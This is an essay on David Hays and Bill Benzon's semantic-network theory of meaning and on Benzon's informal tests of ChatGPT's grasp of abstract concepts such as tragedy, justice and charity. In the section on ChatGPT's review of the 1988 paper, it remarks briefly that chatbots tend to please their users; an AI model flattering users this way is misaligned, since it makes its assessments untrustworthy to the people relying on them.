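# Bill Benzon and David Hays's cognitive networks, and how Benzon uses them to interpret language models

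## How Hays and Benzon modelled meaning as a network, 1968–1981

Starting in 1974, David G. Hays and William (Bill) Benzon developed a theory that the mind holds meaning as a network of concepts and the relations between them, built on perception and movement. Hays was one of the founders of computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. According to *David G. Hays, 66, a Developer Of Language Study by Computer* (Saxon, 1995), he led that work at the RAND Corporation in California from 1955 to 1968 and then taught at the State University of New York at Buffalo until 1980. Benzon recounts in *Hays Tradition* that he came to Buffalo in 1973 to take a doctorate in English, met Hays the next spring and joined his research group. The two worked together until Hays died in 1995.

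Since 2022 Benzon has used the theory to interpret language models. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text; ChatGPT is a product built on one. It isn't obvious that a theory based on hand-built networks should apply to systems that learn from text, and Benzon (2019) described the differences in *What's AI*. The makers of a hand-built network choose the kinds of node and link and put the knowledge in themselves, while a statistical system learns to imitate, indirectly, the knowledge that people have already put into their texts. A hand-built network depends on which nodes connect and how they are labelled. A statistical system has no labels and relies instead on the distances between words in a space of very many dimensions.

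### Words defined by other words

Hays and Benzon started from "Semantic Memory", a 1968 book chapter by the computer scientist Ross Quillian. In *Pursuing Lust in the Web of Language*, Benzon (2011) describes its basic idea as an old one, that the meaning of a word lies in its relations with other words. Quillian (1966) shows how he turned this idea into a computer model in a thesis report, also titled *Semantic Memory*.

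Quillian patterned his model of memory on the dictionary. Each sense of a word has one main node, which links to a small arrangement of other nodes standing for the words in its definition. Each of those nodes points to its own main node elsewhere in the memory, which has its own definition, and so on. The full concept of "machine" is everything one can reach by following links from "machine" until nothing new turns up. Quillian was explicit that everything in the memory is defined by some arrangement of other things in the memory, so no word is basic.

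Quillian's program looked for a connection between two words. It searched outwards from each in alternation, marking every node it reached, until one search reached a node the other had marked. From "cry" and "comfort" it arrived at "sad", and printed in stilted English that to cry is, among other things, to make a sad sound, while to comfort can be to make something less sad. It did better with "plant" and "live". It linked part of the definition of "plant" (it gets food from the air) to part of the definition of "food" (a living being must take it in to stay alive). Nobody had entered that connection as a single fact, and Quillian counted it as an inference. Memory limits restricted him to the definitions of about twenty words at a time.

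Quillian admitted that he had sidestepped the question of how people acquire concepts. A trained adult, whom he called a "coder", built the memory mostly by hand, using the dictionary and the common knowledge needed to read one. Quillian had hoped that once a few words were in place, the machine could read definitions of new words and add them to its memory. After two years he concluded that this was much too difficult given what was known at the time. Language models now do roughly what he had planned, building a stock of meanings by reading, though by quite different means.

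Benzon's own teaching example is smaller than any of Quillian's, and it is enough to show how such a network works. It has four concepts and three links:

- *dog* to *animal*, with the label ISA (a dog is an animal)
- *dog* to *eat*, with the label AGENT (the dog does the eating)
- *liver* to *eat*, with the label PATIENT (the liver undergoes it)

Hays distinguished two sorts of operation on a network like this, one of which is path tracing. As someone hears "dog eats liver", the path runs from *dog* across the AGENT link to *eat*, then across the PATIENT link to *liver*. If the path also includes the ISA link, it yields the information that an animal is eating liver, which the sentence didn't state.

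The other is pattern matching. Suppose the network also holds *child* as the AGENT of *throw* and *ball* as its PATIENT. The two fragments share no concepts, but they have the same arrangement of a doer, an action and a thing acted on. Only the connections matter, not the size or orientation of the fragments on the page. Neither fragment contains the resemblance, so something outside both has to compare them. Benzon, citing Hays, thinks this requires a second network over the first, or some similar structure.

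### What Hays put underneath

A network of this sort has two problems. The first is that it connects words only to other words. The entry for *dog* leads to *animal*, which leads to more words, so a system built only from these links would contain a lot of information about how words are related but none about dogs themselves. People have made much the same complaint about language models. Quillian was aware of the problem and thought that, with extra links, a single store might serve both language and perception, but he called this speculation and didn't develop it further.

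The second difficulty is choosing which kinds of link to use. Quillian used six, the last two of which together allowed any node to name a relation between any two others. He saw no alternative, because in ordinary language almost anything can serve as a relationship. But this leaves the choice to the taste of whoever builds the network. Benzon (2026), in *Language is a lower-dimensional projection of high-dimensional neural dynamics*, describes this as a general problem with the classical networks, whose makers could never find just the right set of node and link types.

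Hays addressed the first difficulty with the sensorimotor schema, a pattern of perception or movement that gives a concrete concept its meaning. Sensory schemas govern how we see, hear, smell, touch and taste a thing, and motor schemas govern what we do with it. The nodes for *dog*, *eat* and *liver* each rest on such schemas. Abstract concepts have no smell or shape, so Hays used metalingual definition for them, in which a word names a pattern in the network itself.

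For the second difficulty, Hays turned to William Powers, whose theory of behaviour Hays's research group was reading in 1974. Powers (1973) held that "behavior is the control of perception", whereas conventional psychology, as Richard Marken puts it in his foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989), treats behaviour as movement that something evokes. A driver on a windy road, for example, moves her arms however she must to keep the view through the windscreen as she wants it, rather than making a fixed series of movements. Powers pictured the nervous system as a stack of such feedback loops. The lowest loops control intensities, and those above them control sensations, configurations, sequences and programs, in that order. Programs were the highest level Hays used.

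Hays developed the stack into a theory of concepts in *Cognitive structures* (1981), a book he had finished in 1975 and circulated informally for six years. In Benzon's later summaries, a schema's level in the stack determines what type of node represents it. *The Web of Knowledge* (Benzon 2018) gives the version from his 1978 dissertation. In that version, sensations become properties, which English expresses with adjectives and adverbs. Configurations become entities, expressed with nouns such as *dog*. Sequences become events, expressed with intransitive verbs such as *walk*. Programs become plans, expressed with transitive verbs, such as *eat* when it takes an object. Bare intensities get no node.

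That level, which Hays called order, is one of six parameters of perception in the book. The others are channel, scope, salience, focality and lifespan. A node's values on these parameters define it, and the difference in values between two nodes defines the link between them. *Dog* and *animal*, for instance, are both entities but differ in how much detail they carry. On Benzon's account, that sort of difference marks a family of links that seems to include ISA. In principle, then, one could erase the link's label from the diagram and work it out from the nodes.

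Benzon's claim that Hays "dissolved" the problem of node and link types looks too strong. The builder no longer picks relations from an open list, which is a real gain, but someone still had to choose the six parameters, and their values have to come from perceptual equipment that a diagram lacks. Two of Hays's students, Teiji Furugori and Brian Phillips, ran networks of this family on computers. Furugori simulated the memory processes involved in driving a car, and Phillips worked on judging whether a passage is coherent. Benzon places both dissertations in the phase before *Cognitive Structures*. They are evidence that the labelled network could run on a machine, but they did not test the grounding in perception.

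### The model of Sonnet 129

As a student at Johns Hopkins, Benzon noticed that Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" divides into threes, with further threes nested inside them. The pattern looked to him like a trace of computation, and he went to Buffalo to apprentice himself to Hays in the hope of explaining it. He didn't manage to, and Benzon (2015), in *On the Poverty of Literary Cognitivism 2*, says that he took up Shakespeare's Sonnet 129, "The expense of spirit in a waste of shame", as a fallback. He wrote about the sonnet in "Cognitive Networks and Literary Semantics", which the journal *MLN* published in 1976, and then made it the main example of his dissertation.

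The article contains eleven diagrams. Benzon drew them before writing the prose that explains them, because he found prose a very poor medium for thinking about such structures. He had learned to draw such diagrams over about three months of weekly sessions, in which he brought Hays one or a few and Hays explained why they didn't work. In *ChatGPT tries to create a semantic network model for Shakespeare’s Sonnet 129*, a paper about the chatbot's failure at the same task, Benzon (2025) recalls covering 30, 40 or more sheets of paper before he settled on the published set. He would draw, trace paths through the drawing to see whether they produced what the poem needed, and revise. He doesn't regard this as an algorithm or as formal reasoning. The model is therefore one skilled reader's construction, and nobody has a procedure that would guarantee a second reader arrived at the same diagrams.

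Benzon's 2011 retelling reduces all this to two short sequences. At the centre of the poem is a story in three parts. A man wants someone, and will do anything to get what he wants. He has sex. He is then disgusted and ashamed. Call the parts desire, sex and shame. In the network each has a node, and a further node stands for the whole story. Benzon then went through the poem and marked, phrase by phrase, which node the words draw on:

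| Lines | Words | Part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "The expense of spirit …" | the whole story |
| 2–4 | "till action, lust / Is perjured …" | desire |
| 5 | "Enjoyed no sooner but despised straight" | sex, shame |
| 6–7 | "Past reason hunted …" | desire, sex, shame |
| 7–8 | "a swallowed bait …" | the bait story |
| 9 | "Mad in pursuit and in possession so" | desire, sex |
| 10 | "Had, having, and in quest to have, extreme" | shame, sex, desire, the whole story |
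| 11 | "A bliss in proof, and proved, a very woe" | sex, shame |
| 12 | "Before, a joy proposed, behind, a dream" | desire, shame |

(In line 10 Benzon's marking actually puts "in quest to have" under shame. This must be a slip, since one is in quest of a thing before one has it.)

The story has a fixed order, but Shakespeare does not keep to it. The right-hand column, leaving out the bait, shows him going forwards through desire, sex and shame three times, first in about three and a half lines, then in a line and a half, then in one line and the single word "Had". He then goes backwards to desire, and after that he skips about. A critic could notice this without a network, but the network provides a fixed order to compare the text with, so readers can check a claim such as "the third quatrain moves quickly back and forth" word by word and find any mistakes in it.

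Benzon regards this separation as the main lesson of the work: "The text is one thing, the model is another." The reader brings the network, and the poem is one of many possible paths through it. When Jack says of Jill that he wants her, he draws on the first part of the same story, and when Jill thinks at the end of the evening what a let-down that was, she draws on the third. Benzon also uses the separation to criticize language models. He argued in April 2026 that a system trained on written texts necessarily merges two things that people keep separate, the store of meanings and the machinery that puts them into sentences, and therefore lacks the flexibility and precision of the human system. He infers this from the training material and offers no measurements from inside any model to support it. The models might have learned some such division anyway.

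Benzon uses pattern matching to explain the simile in lines 7 and 8, where Shakespeare compares satisfied lust to bait laid on purpose to drive mad the animal that swallows it. Benzon draws this too as a sequence of three events, in which the bait is laid, the animal swallows it, and the animal goes mad. The sequence has the same form as desire, sex and shame, and on his account this shared form lets the simile work.

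The two stories match less closely than they appear to in the diagram. In the lust story, one man performs all three steps. In the bait story, the hunter performs the first step and the animal the other two, so an AGENT link from the first step would lead to a different node, and labels are supposed to matter in this type of network. Starting the animal's story when it sees the bait would make the three steps line up, but then the hunter would have no counterpart in the lust story. Either way, the events in both stories follow the same order, from lure to taking to madness, and that may be enough for a simile.

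In the couplet that follows, Shakespeare says that all the world knows "this" well but nobody knows how to avoid it. Benzon takes "this" to refer to everything the first twelve lines have called up, "in one big conceptual lump". The couplet makes a statement about that whole pattern as one object, so no single node for desire, sex or shame can represent it, and neither can a path through those nodes. The network needs further structure for what the world knows, and Benzon sketched some in the 1976 article and in later work.

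The couplet thus requires the same kind of step as pattern matching did, from a network to something that can treat parts of that network as things. Hays and Benzon thought this step mattered well beyond poetry. In *Metagram Software* (1981), a report for the US Air Force mostly about programming, they defined a more powerful system as one that can think or talk about what a weaker system can only do, because the more powerful system has names for patterns of concepts in the weaker one. They conceded that one could illustrate this claim to greater power but not prove it.

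### What the model leaves out

Benzon thinks that even a complete network for the sonnet, with its metre and rhyme accounted for, would only describe what happens in a reader's mind. It would not explain why the poem uses these concepts, in this order, in words that sound like this. Jack and Jill use the same piece of network, but people don't reprint what they say as they do the sonnet. Until we can explain the poem's choices, he writes, we don't know what makes it a poem, or which of its features are essential and which are accidental. He still defends description, pointing out that Watson and Crick's double helix was also a description, though he adds that his account of the sonnet is not in that class.

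The model is selective even as a description. Benzon's marking gives each phrase one place in one story, whereas Kit Fryatt, who discusses the sonnet alongside a poem by John Berryman in *Shakespeare and Berryman*, tries to bring out every meaning the words will bear. Benzon claims that all competent readers will divide the poem into three quatrains and a couplet and combine the meanings of the parts in the same order, differing only in the meanings they attach to particular words and phrases. He cites psychological evidence that people process sentences in such units, but he extends the idea to a whole poem "perhaps rashly", in his own words, and reports no experiment with readers.

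Benzon calls a network of this kind "as dumb as rocks" in itself. One can inspect it and analyse it mathematically, but whether it is true of anybody's mind is a separate question that needs evidence. In his view, meaning arises in a subject who is dealing with the world, directly or through a text, and the network is part of what that subject uses to do so. So even if a researcher found a perfect Hays network inside a language model, Benzon's position would not allow the conclusion that the model meant anything by its words.

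The sonnet was the last text Benzon examined in this way. One reason was that he could not imagine the network for a text as large as a Shakespeare play. The other reason came from his first attempt, a student paper on one book of William Carlos Williams's *Paterson*, which he had also submitted to Charlie Altieri, his teacher in contemporary poetry. Altieri found it fascinating, and told him that the poem seemed to be an example in a theory about something other than literature, perhaps the mind. Benzon bristled at this, but later decided that Altieri was right and that the same was true of his work on the sonnet.

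## From five principles of natural intelligence to networks built on brain dynamics, 1988–2022

In 1985, Benzon and Hays began writing down the theory of the mind to which, according to Altieri, Benzon's diagrams belonged. Benzon (2026), in *Natural intelligence Revisited*, recalls that they first had to discover what their views were. At his parents' kitchen table, they listed about 50 findings, models and ideas to include, from neuroscience and evolutionary biology to linguistics and computing. They sorted the list into five groups and arrived at a principle for each. Hays thought the result felt like "bedrock". Their paper took three years to reach print.

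Benzon and Hays (1988), in *Principles and development of natural intelligence*, proposed that five principles of information processing produce five classes of mental phenomena. They gave each principle a location in the brain and a date in evolution:

| Principle | What it explains | Where in the brain | First appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | feeling | reticular formation | vertebrates |
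| Diagonalization | coherence | neocortex | reptiles |
| Decision | action | modally differentiated cortex | mammals |
| Figural (or finitization) | how descriptions and whole impressions combine | secondary cortical areas | primates |
| Indexing | analysis | the neural mechanisms of language | modern humans |

### What the principles do

The modal principle starts with an animal's two environments, its body and the world outside. The animal can meet most of its body's needs, such as food, only by acting on the outside world. It can't eat, fight and sleep all at once, so something has to commit the whole brain to one activity. Benzon and Hays adopted a 1969 model by Warren McCulloch and two colleagues in which the reticular formation, a very old network of cells in the brainstem, does this. McCulloch's group listed 15 such activities, or modes. Signals reach the reticular formation from all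 over the brain, the modes compete, and the winning mode gets the brain areas it needs. In eating mode, the reticular formation keeps the animal eating until it is no longer hungry, while other parts of the brain work out what to eat and how.

Benzon later read Sonnet 129 this way, treating desire, sex and remorse as three modes. In his reading, the man can't reason his way out of the cycle because the reasoning parts of his brain don't control the reticular formation. This reading of the couplet is appealing, but remorse is very different from eating or grooming. Benzon also admitted that he was unclear about how the brain regulates human modes such as writing and calculating.

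Benzon and Hays call diagonalization the basic principle and say it produces coherence. In linear algebra, diagonalizing a matrix means finding axes along which it acts independently, which reduces a table of mutual influences to a short list of separate ones. If they meant it in this sense, the cortex would be turning many overlapping signals into a few stable patterns.

The decision principle combines positive and negative feedback loops. Negative feedback reduces a difference, as when Powers's driver corrects her steering. Positive feedback enlarges a difference, so a slight preference for one action can grow until it suppresses the others. Presumably an animal with both can commit to an action and then carry it out accurately.

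On this theory, the simplest vertebrates have only the modal principle. Benzon (2021), in *Attractor nets, from basic vertebrates to humans*, quotes the 1988 paper's description of these animals, whose behaviour consists of "on-blocks" that each join an innate trigger to a fixed programme of movement. For example, a frog might snap at any small dark thing that moves past, but only if the frog is in eating mode. One on-block seldom or never leads to another by itself.

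The fourth principle goes back to a conversation between Benzon and Hays, which Benzon (2022) recalls in *Symbols, holograms, and diagrams*. They were discussing a network in which a bird had a head, a body, two wings and a tail. But wings have feathers, feathers have shafts and shafts have barbs, and it seems that such a diagram should include them all. Benzon suggested leaving the feathers to the sensorimotor schema. The network then needs only enough detail to tell one kind of bird from another, and a naturalist can add more. This illustrates at least one version of the problem of finitization, which is that a mind has to make do with a finite description of a thing whose detail has no obvious end.

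The figural principle is Benzon and Hays's name for the interweaving of two kinds of representation, descriptions in words or symbols and impressions of the whole. A short description is enough to identify a square, whereas an equally precise impression of the whole would be more complex. A face is simpler to represent as a whole than to describe with the same precision. Some objects have no simple representation of either kind and require both together. Benzon and Hays took the contrast between the two kinds from the mathematician Miriam Yevick, who had worked it out for visual objects, and extended it to all the senses and to thought in general.

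Benzon describes that extension as "annoying, if not flat-out hubristic", in the way of theoreticians. In *What Miriam Yevick Saw* (Benzon 2025), he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has done the mathematics for it. He still uses it in that paper to define intelligence as the capacity to assign computing resources to symbolic or neural processes according to the problem. He admits that this definition is speculative, but prefers it to the usual one, roughly the ability to solve problems and achieve goals, because it gives researchers a mechanism to look for. That is a fair reason to try it, but it doesn't make up for the missing mathematics.

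### The order of the principles

Benzon and Hays claim that a brain can't implement any of these principles until it has implemented the one before it. One can roughly fill in the reasons. Stored patterns are of little use to an animal unless something, such as a mode, marks which ones matter to it. An animal can't choose well between actions unless it perceives its situation stably. Describing a complicated object piece by piece means choosing what to attend to next, so the figural principle needs decision. Words can give access only to units the mind has already formed.

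The last step is the most convincing. But evolution could have produced crude forms of several principles together and then refined them in parallel, so this kind of dependence doesn't show that the principles arrived one at a time in separate groups of animals. Benzon and Hays also match the order to language acquisition and to Jean Piaget's stages of children's intellectual development. Piaget is best known for four stages, so the five principles fit only if a stage is split or two principles share a stage.

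The anatomy fits the proposed order badly. Benzon and Hays locate diagonalization in the neocortex but date it to reptiles, whereas Pearce (2017) describes a six-layered neocortex as a feature of complex vertebrates such as mammals. Living reptiles have a simpler cortex, mostly with three layers. Diagonalization could have begun in that simpler tissue, but then the neocortex isn't what makes it possible. The figural principle has a similar problem, because rats and cats have secondary sensory areas too. The modal principle fits better, because even lampreys, whose ancestors separated from those of jawed vertebrates about 500 million years ago, have a reticular formation.

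The sequence itself is doubtful. Mammals and living reptiles descend from a common ancestor, and neither is an earlier version of the other. Crows plan and use tools without a six-layered cortex. Pearce counts insects and octopuses among the animals with the most complex brains, but the sequence leaves them out because it begins with vertebrates.

Andrew Barron and colleagues have since proposed a different history, also in five steps, though the match is probably a coincidence given how Benzon and Hays arrived at their five. According to Macquarie University's *New research* (2023), Barron's group concluded that five major changes in computing capacity over a billion years had led to five fundamentally different types of brain, each suited to its purpose. They think engineers can still learn from the coordination of a jellyfish.

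### A second opinion from ChatGPT

By 2026 the research behind the 1988 paper was four decades old. In *Natural intelligence Revisited* Benzon describes giving the paper to ChatGPT 5.2 and asking where it now looked prescient, where it looked dated and what problems it left open. ChatGPT's response described the paper as an "ambitious synthetic manifesto" rather than a correct theory of mind, and Benzon accepted that verdict ("I'll take it"). The response listed the simplified anatomy and the evolutionary staging as dated, and several central ideas as still relevant, including the interaction of holistic with symbolic processing and the role of language in controlling thought. It was also favorable to a section on how the five principles work together, which Benzon and Hays had cut for length.

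ChatGPT's review is weak evidence. Benzon asked for it, told ChatGPT that the paper was his, and chose not to argue with the result. Chatbots tend to please their users, so the criticisms probably deserve more weight than the praise, and the criticism of the staging agrees with the anatomy. The ideas that ChatGPT praised are also so general that few researchers would object to them.

Benzon's reading of the verdict is also questionable. He says that he and Hays already had ideas about how the mind computes, and turned to brains, evolution and child development to constrain them. He takes this to be the "central agenda" that, according to ChatGPT, had held up. But the anatomy and the evolutionary staging were two of the constraints. If Benzon and Hays got those wrong, the support for the principles has to come mainly from how well they explain behaviour.

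### Concepts as basins of attraction

The 1988 paper did not explain how a sheet of neurons could hold anything as specific as the network for *dog*. Benzon sketched an answer in 2003 and returned to it in *Relational Nets Over Attractors, A Primer* (Benzon 2022). He believes that symbols are the best way to describe the highest processes of human intelligence, but that the brain's basic processes aren't symbolic. He therefore needed a way to build symbolic thought from nonsymbolic processes, and he drew on the work of three other people to develop one.

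Walter Freeman studied how patches of olfactory cortex respond to smells. Following him, Benzon treats a patch of cortex as a dynamic system. One can picture its state as a point moving through a space with one dimension for each neuron's activity. Some regions of this space are basins of attraction, which means that activity starting anywhere in one of them settles into the same stable pattern.

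Nobody can draw a space with that many dimensions, so Benzon turns to Peter Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, whose few dimensions each represent a quality. Colours, for example, fit into a space of hue, saturation and brightness. Benzon assumes that the dynamics of each patch reduce to a space like this. He takes Gärdenfors's work "at face value" and doesn't test the assumption.

The notation comes from Sydney Lamb, a linguist of Hays's generation. Unlike in the networks of the 1970s, the links carry the content and the nodes are the logical operators AND and OR. In Benzon's adaptation each link stands for a basin of attraction, and he calls the whole thing a relational network over attractors. He divides the cortex, loosely, into areas that interact by two rules:

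- An area can be in only one of its basins at a time, so its basins are alternatives (exclusive OR).
- An area enters a particular basin when several other areas supply the right outputs together (AND).

In *Attractor Nets*, Benzon (2011) had described an earlier version in which inputs put a network under "stress", and each pattern of stress had its own path back to a particular attractor. Once settled, a network was always in one of its basins. By 2022 he had noticed that an area might not enter any basin, and that the theory still had to account for this.

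Benzon decided that any animal that coordinates its senses with its movements needs such a network, not only animals with language. The on-block of 1988 is a small example, in which a frog snaps when it is in eating mode AND sees a small moving thing.

### Beagles, collies and dogs

Benzon (2022), in *Eureka! Have I Found It?*, draws the same piece of knowledge in both notations. In the old one, links labeled VAR, for variety, connect *beagle* and *collie* to *dog*. Other nodes stand for the perceptual schemas and the words. The diagram shows that beagles and collies are varieties of dog, but not what happens in the mind of someone using that fact.

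Benzon published the new diagram without explaining how it works, but one can apply his rules to the example. Suppose that one area of cortex responds to an animal's coat, another to its ears and another to its voice. When these settle into the basins for a short coat, hanging ears and baying, their outputs together push a further area into its beagle basin. A long coat, folded ears and a sharp bark push that area into its collie basin instead, and it can't be in both. Either result helps to push another area into its dog basin. The wiring replaces the label VAR, since beagle OR collie leads to dog.

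For this to work, *dog* and *beagle* have to belong to different areas. If they shared one, nobody could hold both in mind at once, and recognising a beagle as a dog would mean switching from one to the other. This turns a claim about meaning into a claim about anatomy, which researchers could in principle check. Benzon says the new diagrams have "fairly direct empirical implications" that the old ones never had, and this seems to be an example.

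He also values the AND and OR nodes because they specify processing by showing what has to happen before something else can, whereas the old diagrams left the reader to trace a path. But the new diagrams are harder to read and draw. By May 2022 Benzon had drawn perhaps a hundred, compared with thousands in the old notation. He drew them by imagining how they might lie on the cortex, without consulting anatomical data. He accepts that someone will eventually have to match the areas in his diagrams to real areas of the cortex, and until then the anatomical claims stay untested. He expects his constructions to be coherent enough to lead to better ones, but not to be correct.

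Roles are a harder problem. The old labels AGENT and PATIENT distinguished a dog that bites a man from a man who bites a dog. A plain AND requires only that *dog*, *bite* and *man* are present, which is true in both cases. A builder could add separate links for the dog as biter and the dog as bitten, but would have to do the same for everything else that can bite.

Abstract words make this worse. The pattern behind a metalingual definition, such as the pattern shared by several stories of charity, depends on who does what to whom. It would extend over many areas and some length of time, whereas a basin belongs to a single area. Benzon says it isn't clear to him how to handle metalingual definitions, or definitions by metaphor. This is a large gap in the new notation, which for now suits concrete words like "beagle" better than abstract ones like "charity".

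### Words as an index

Indexing appears in both the 1988 paper and the 2022 notation. Benzon divides the network roughly into a general part and a linguistic part. The form of a word, such as the sound of "beagle", is a basin in the linguistic part. If the word is concrete, that basin connects to one in the general part, so hearing "beagle" can put some of the brain into the state that seeing a beagle would. Words lead to content in the general network without containing it, much as the entries in a book's index lead to its pages.

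A person can therefore use one word to call up something that isn't there and another to pick out a part of it. This is presumably why Benzon and Hays connect indexing with analysis. In *Language is a lower-dimensional projection of high-dimensional neural dynamics*, Benzon adds that indexing gives people fine control over memory and planning, which they exercise through the structure of sentences and longer discourse.

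Benzon takes his account of how children acquire the index from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. *Some thoughts on lexemes, the dome, and inner speech* (Benzon, 2018) explains it with the command "look at the bunny". When an adult says this, the child's brain analyses the sounds and activates a plan for directing her gaze. Later she says such things aloud to herself, and her brain turns the sounds into action in the same way. Eventually she says them silently. People ordinarily call this silent speech thinking, though Benzon allows that other mental activity may count as thought in a different sense.

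Benzon cites an experiment by Thomas Whitford and colleagues in support. Participants silently produced a speech sound at the exact moment they heard one. The brain's electrical response to the heard sound was weaker, but only when the two sounds matched. Brains often dampen their response to the expected results of their own movements, so inner speech may be a special kind of overt speech. That fits Vygotsky's account, but the experiment doesn't test whether words connect to basins of attraction.

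Benzon combines these ideas to define thinking as using words to move through the general network, adding new basins and building new patterns over them in the process. The path tracing of the 1970s has become movement through brain states. Words also leave the route largely unconstrained. A frog's next move depends on its mode and on what passes in front of it, whereas a person can go from beagles to Shakespeare because someone mentioned both.

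*Relational Nets Over Attractors, A Primer* defines an indexed mind as a general network with an indexing network linked to it. Benzon accepts in principle that a machine could have such a mind. He calls a mind artificial if humans engineer it from inanimate matter, and autonomous once it can pay for its own computing with the services it provides. But a system that has learned only from words seems to fall short of the definition, because it has plenty of material for an index but lacks a general network, grounded in perception and action, for the index to lead to.

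This conclusion follows from Benzon's definitions, but it goes further than his April 2026 claim that language models merge the store of meanings with the machinery of sentences. One objection is that people who have general networks wrote the texts, and those texts carry many traces of how beagles, collies and dogs are related. A system that predicts such texts well may have to build something that performs some of the general network's functions. It would still lack the connection to perception, unless it also learned from images or sound. That lack should matter least for words such as "charity", whose meaning, according to Hays, lies in the pattern of a story.

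## Testing ChatGPT on justice and charity, 2022–2026

Hays's standard example of an abstract concept was charity, which he defined as doing something nice for someone without thought of reward. The word names a whole arrangement of people, acts and motives, rather than something one can point to, like a dog. If a woman pays a stranger's rent and expects nothing back, that is a story about charity, and so is any other story with the same arrangement. Hays called defining a word this way metalingual definition, after the linguist Roman Jakobson's term for using language to talk about language.

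The definition contains another abstract word, "reward". A hundred-dollar bill is a physical object, but Benzon (2023) points out in *Exploring metalingual definition with ChatGPT* that its value as a reward doesn't come from its physical characteristics. So "reward" also needs a definition, which will probably contain more abstract words. When Benzon asked ChatGPT for a common-sense definition of "reward", the answer included "behavior", "achievement" and "incentive". Metalingual definition is recursive because defining one abstract word requires defining others.

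ChatGPT's definitions may not always be stories. It defined "nation" as a group of people with shared ties and a sense of belonging, and Benzon noticed that this wasn't a story. He wondered whether defining every abstract word in the answer, and then every abstract word in those definitions, would lead to stories. Charity may suit Hays's theory unusually well because it is a kind of act.

### Tragedy, by program and by chatbot

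Brian Phillips's program for judging whether a passage is coherent used metalingual definition. In *A Model for Knowledge and Its Application to Discourse Analysis* (1979), Phillips defined tragedy as a situation in which someone does a good act that results in his death. In his network, a CAUSE link joins the act to the death, and further links require that the same person acts and dies. He illustrated the need for this requirement with poisoning, defined as someone ingesting something that makes him ill. If John eats worms and this makes Fred sick, each half of the event fits the definition, but it isn't a poisoning. Phillips showed that checking for the same person requires pattern matching, because path tracing alone can't do it in general.

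Benzon recalls that Phillips tested the program on simple newspaper stories, some tragic and some not, and that it worked. Phillips's own account is more modest. Most of his stories were short reports of drownings that he had asked first-year students to write, and he used them to test a pattern for drowning. The story he tested for tragedy was a *New York Times* item about a man who drowned after rescuing his son from a reservoir. The program had no parser, so it needed the item in network form. It supplied the missing steps (the rescue tired the father, and a tired man in the water may be unable to save himself) and found the pattern for tragedy. Phillips pointed out that the program had made a serious error by confusing wanting to rescue the son with rescuing him. He also acknowledged that he had not yet demonstrated recursive abstraction.

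Benzon later gave ChatGPT Phillips's definition together with six stories of his own, each in a separate session. The stories form three pairs. In both stories of one pair, John frees a driver from a car in a river. In one he then trips, hits his head and dies, and in the other he walks out and calls an ambulance. ChatGPT gave the right verdict on all six stories. Benzon's *Does ChatGPT know what a tragedy is?* contains the transcripts.

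This is the best designed of Benzon's tests, because the stories in each pair differ mainly in how they end. But in its three "no" answers, ChatGPT appealed to the "traditional" or "classical" idea of tragedy, in which a protagonist comes to ruin, and not to the definition Benzon had supplied. A system could also have got all six right by answering "yes" whenever it found a death, since someone dies in each of the three tragedies and nobody dies in the other stories. Benzon needed a story in which Mary pushes a child out of the road and the car kills a passer-by. That would have tested whether ChatGPT checks that the person who does good is the one who dies, which is the point of Phillips's example with the worms.

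### Justice and charity

Benzon began testing ChatGPT on abstract concepts in December 2022, within weeks of its release (Benzon 2022, *Abstract concepts and metalingual definition*). He first asked it to define justice and to explain what Plato says about it in the *Republic*. It did both competently, but he assumed the answer about Plato paraphrased material from the web. The next day he tried a story instead. A man rescues people from a burning office building, but the press and the public ignore him and praise a wealthy chief executive who did nothing. When Benzon asked whether justice was being served, ChatGPT said it was not, because the rescuer deserved the recognition. Benzon then asked it to change the story so that justice was served. ChatGPT kept the fire and the rescue word for word and wrote a new ending, in which everyone celebrates the rescuer and the executive thanks him.

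The verdict is weak evidence. ChatGPT had written the story in an earlier session, and the text included the word "unfairness", so a link between "unfairness" and "injustice" would have been enough to produce the verdict. The rewriting is more impressive, because ChatGPT had to find the part of the story that made it unjust and leave the rest alone.

The charity test came from Richard Fritzon, who had studied with Hays at the same time as Benzon. He asked ChatGPT whether giving someone money is an act of charity if the recipient gives something in return, and whether it is still charity if the recipient says thank you. ChatGPT answered that a return gift matters only if the giver expected it, and that thanks don't cancel charity unless the giver was seeking them. Hays's definition makes the same distinction, since it excludes the thought of reward and not reward itself. But ChatGPT also stated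 a definition almost identical to Hays's, which Fritzon hadn't supplied. That definition is common and presumably appeared many times in ChatGPT's training data.

In 2024 Benzon asked ChatGPT for two stories about justice that didn't use the word. In one, a blacksmith breaks his promise to a rich merchant by mending a poor farmer's plough before finishing the merchant's gates. In the other, a spice seller exposes a trader who uses doctored scales. Benzon then opened a new session, gave ChatGPT the stories one after the other, and asked what each was about. It said the spice seller's story was about justice. It said the blacksmith's story was about integrity, fairness and the needs of others, without mentioning justice. When Benzon asked whether that story could also be about justice, ChatGPT agreed and gave four reasons.

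Benzon was satisfied with this, and noted that his thesaurus lists "fairness" as the first synonym for "justice". But he had banned only one word, and ChatGPT's stories were full of "fairness" and "fair-minded", so they weren't a good test of whether it could recognise justice from the events alone. His follow-up question was also leading. He could have asked whether the blacksmith's story was about a concept that plainly didn't fit, such as revenge, to see whether ChatGPT would find four reasons for that too. Its original answer may have been better, since the blacksmith's choice looks more like compassion than justice.

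All of these tests were single sessions without controls, and Benzon usually ran a prompt only once. In March 2023, he gave ChatGPT its own definition of "nation" from a few days earlier and asked what it defined. It answered "community", and when he had it try again, "ethnic group". It did recover "culture", "beliefs", "evidence" and "observation" from their definitions. Missing "nation" isn't very damaging, because the definition also fits an ethnic group. But two runs of the same prompt produced different answers, so a single good answer about justice could also be partly luck.

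### From the answers to a network

Benzon thinks the model gave good answers because some of its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, represent patterns over words as well as the meanings of single words. He describes such a pattern as a frame with slots. The frame for charity would presumably have slots for a giver, a receiver and a favour, plus a condition on what the giver expects. A slot can take a word or another frame, so the frame for "reward" could fit inside the one for charity. He suggests that a semantic network might be a good language for describing these frames.

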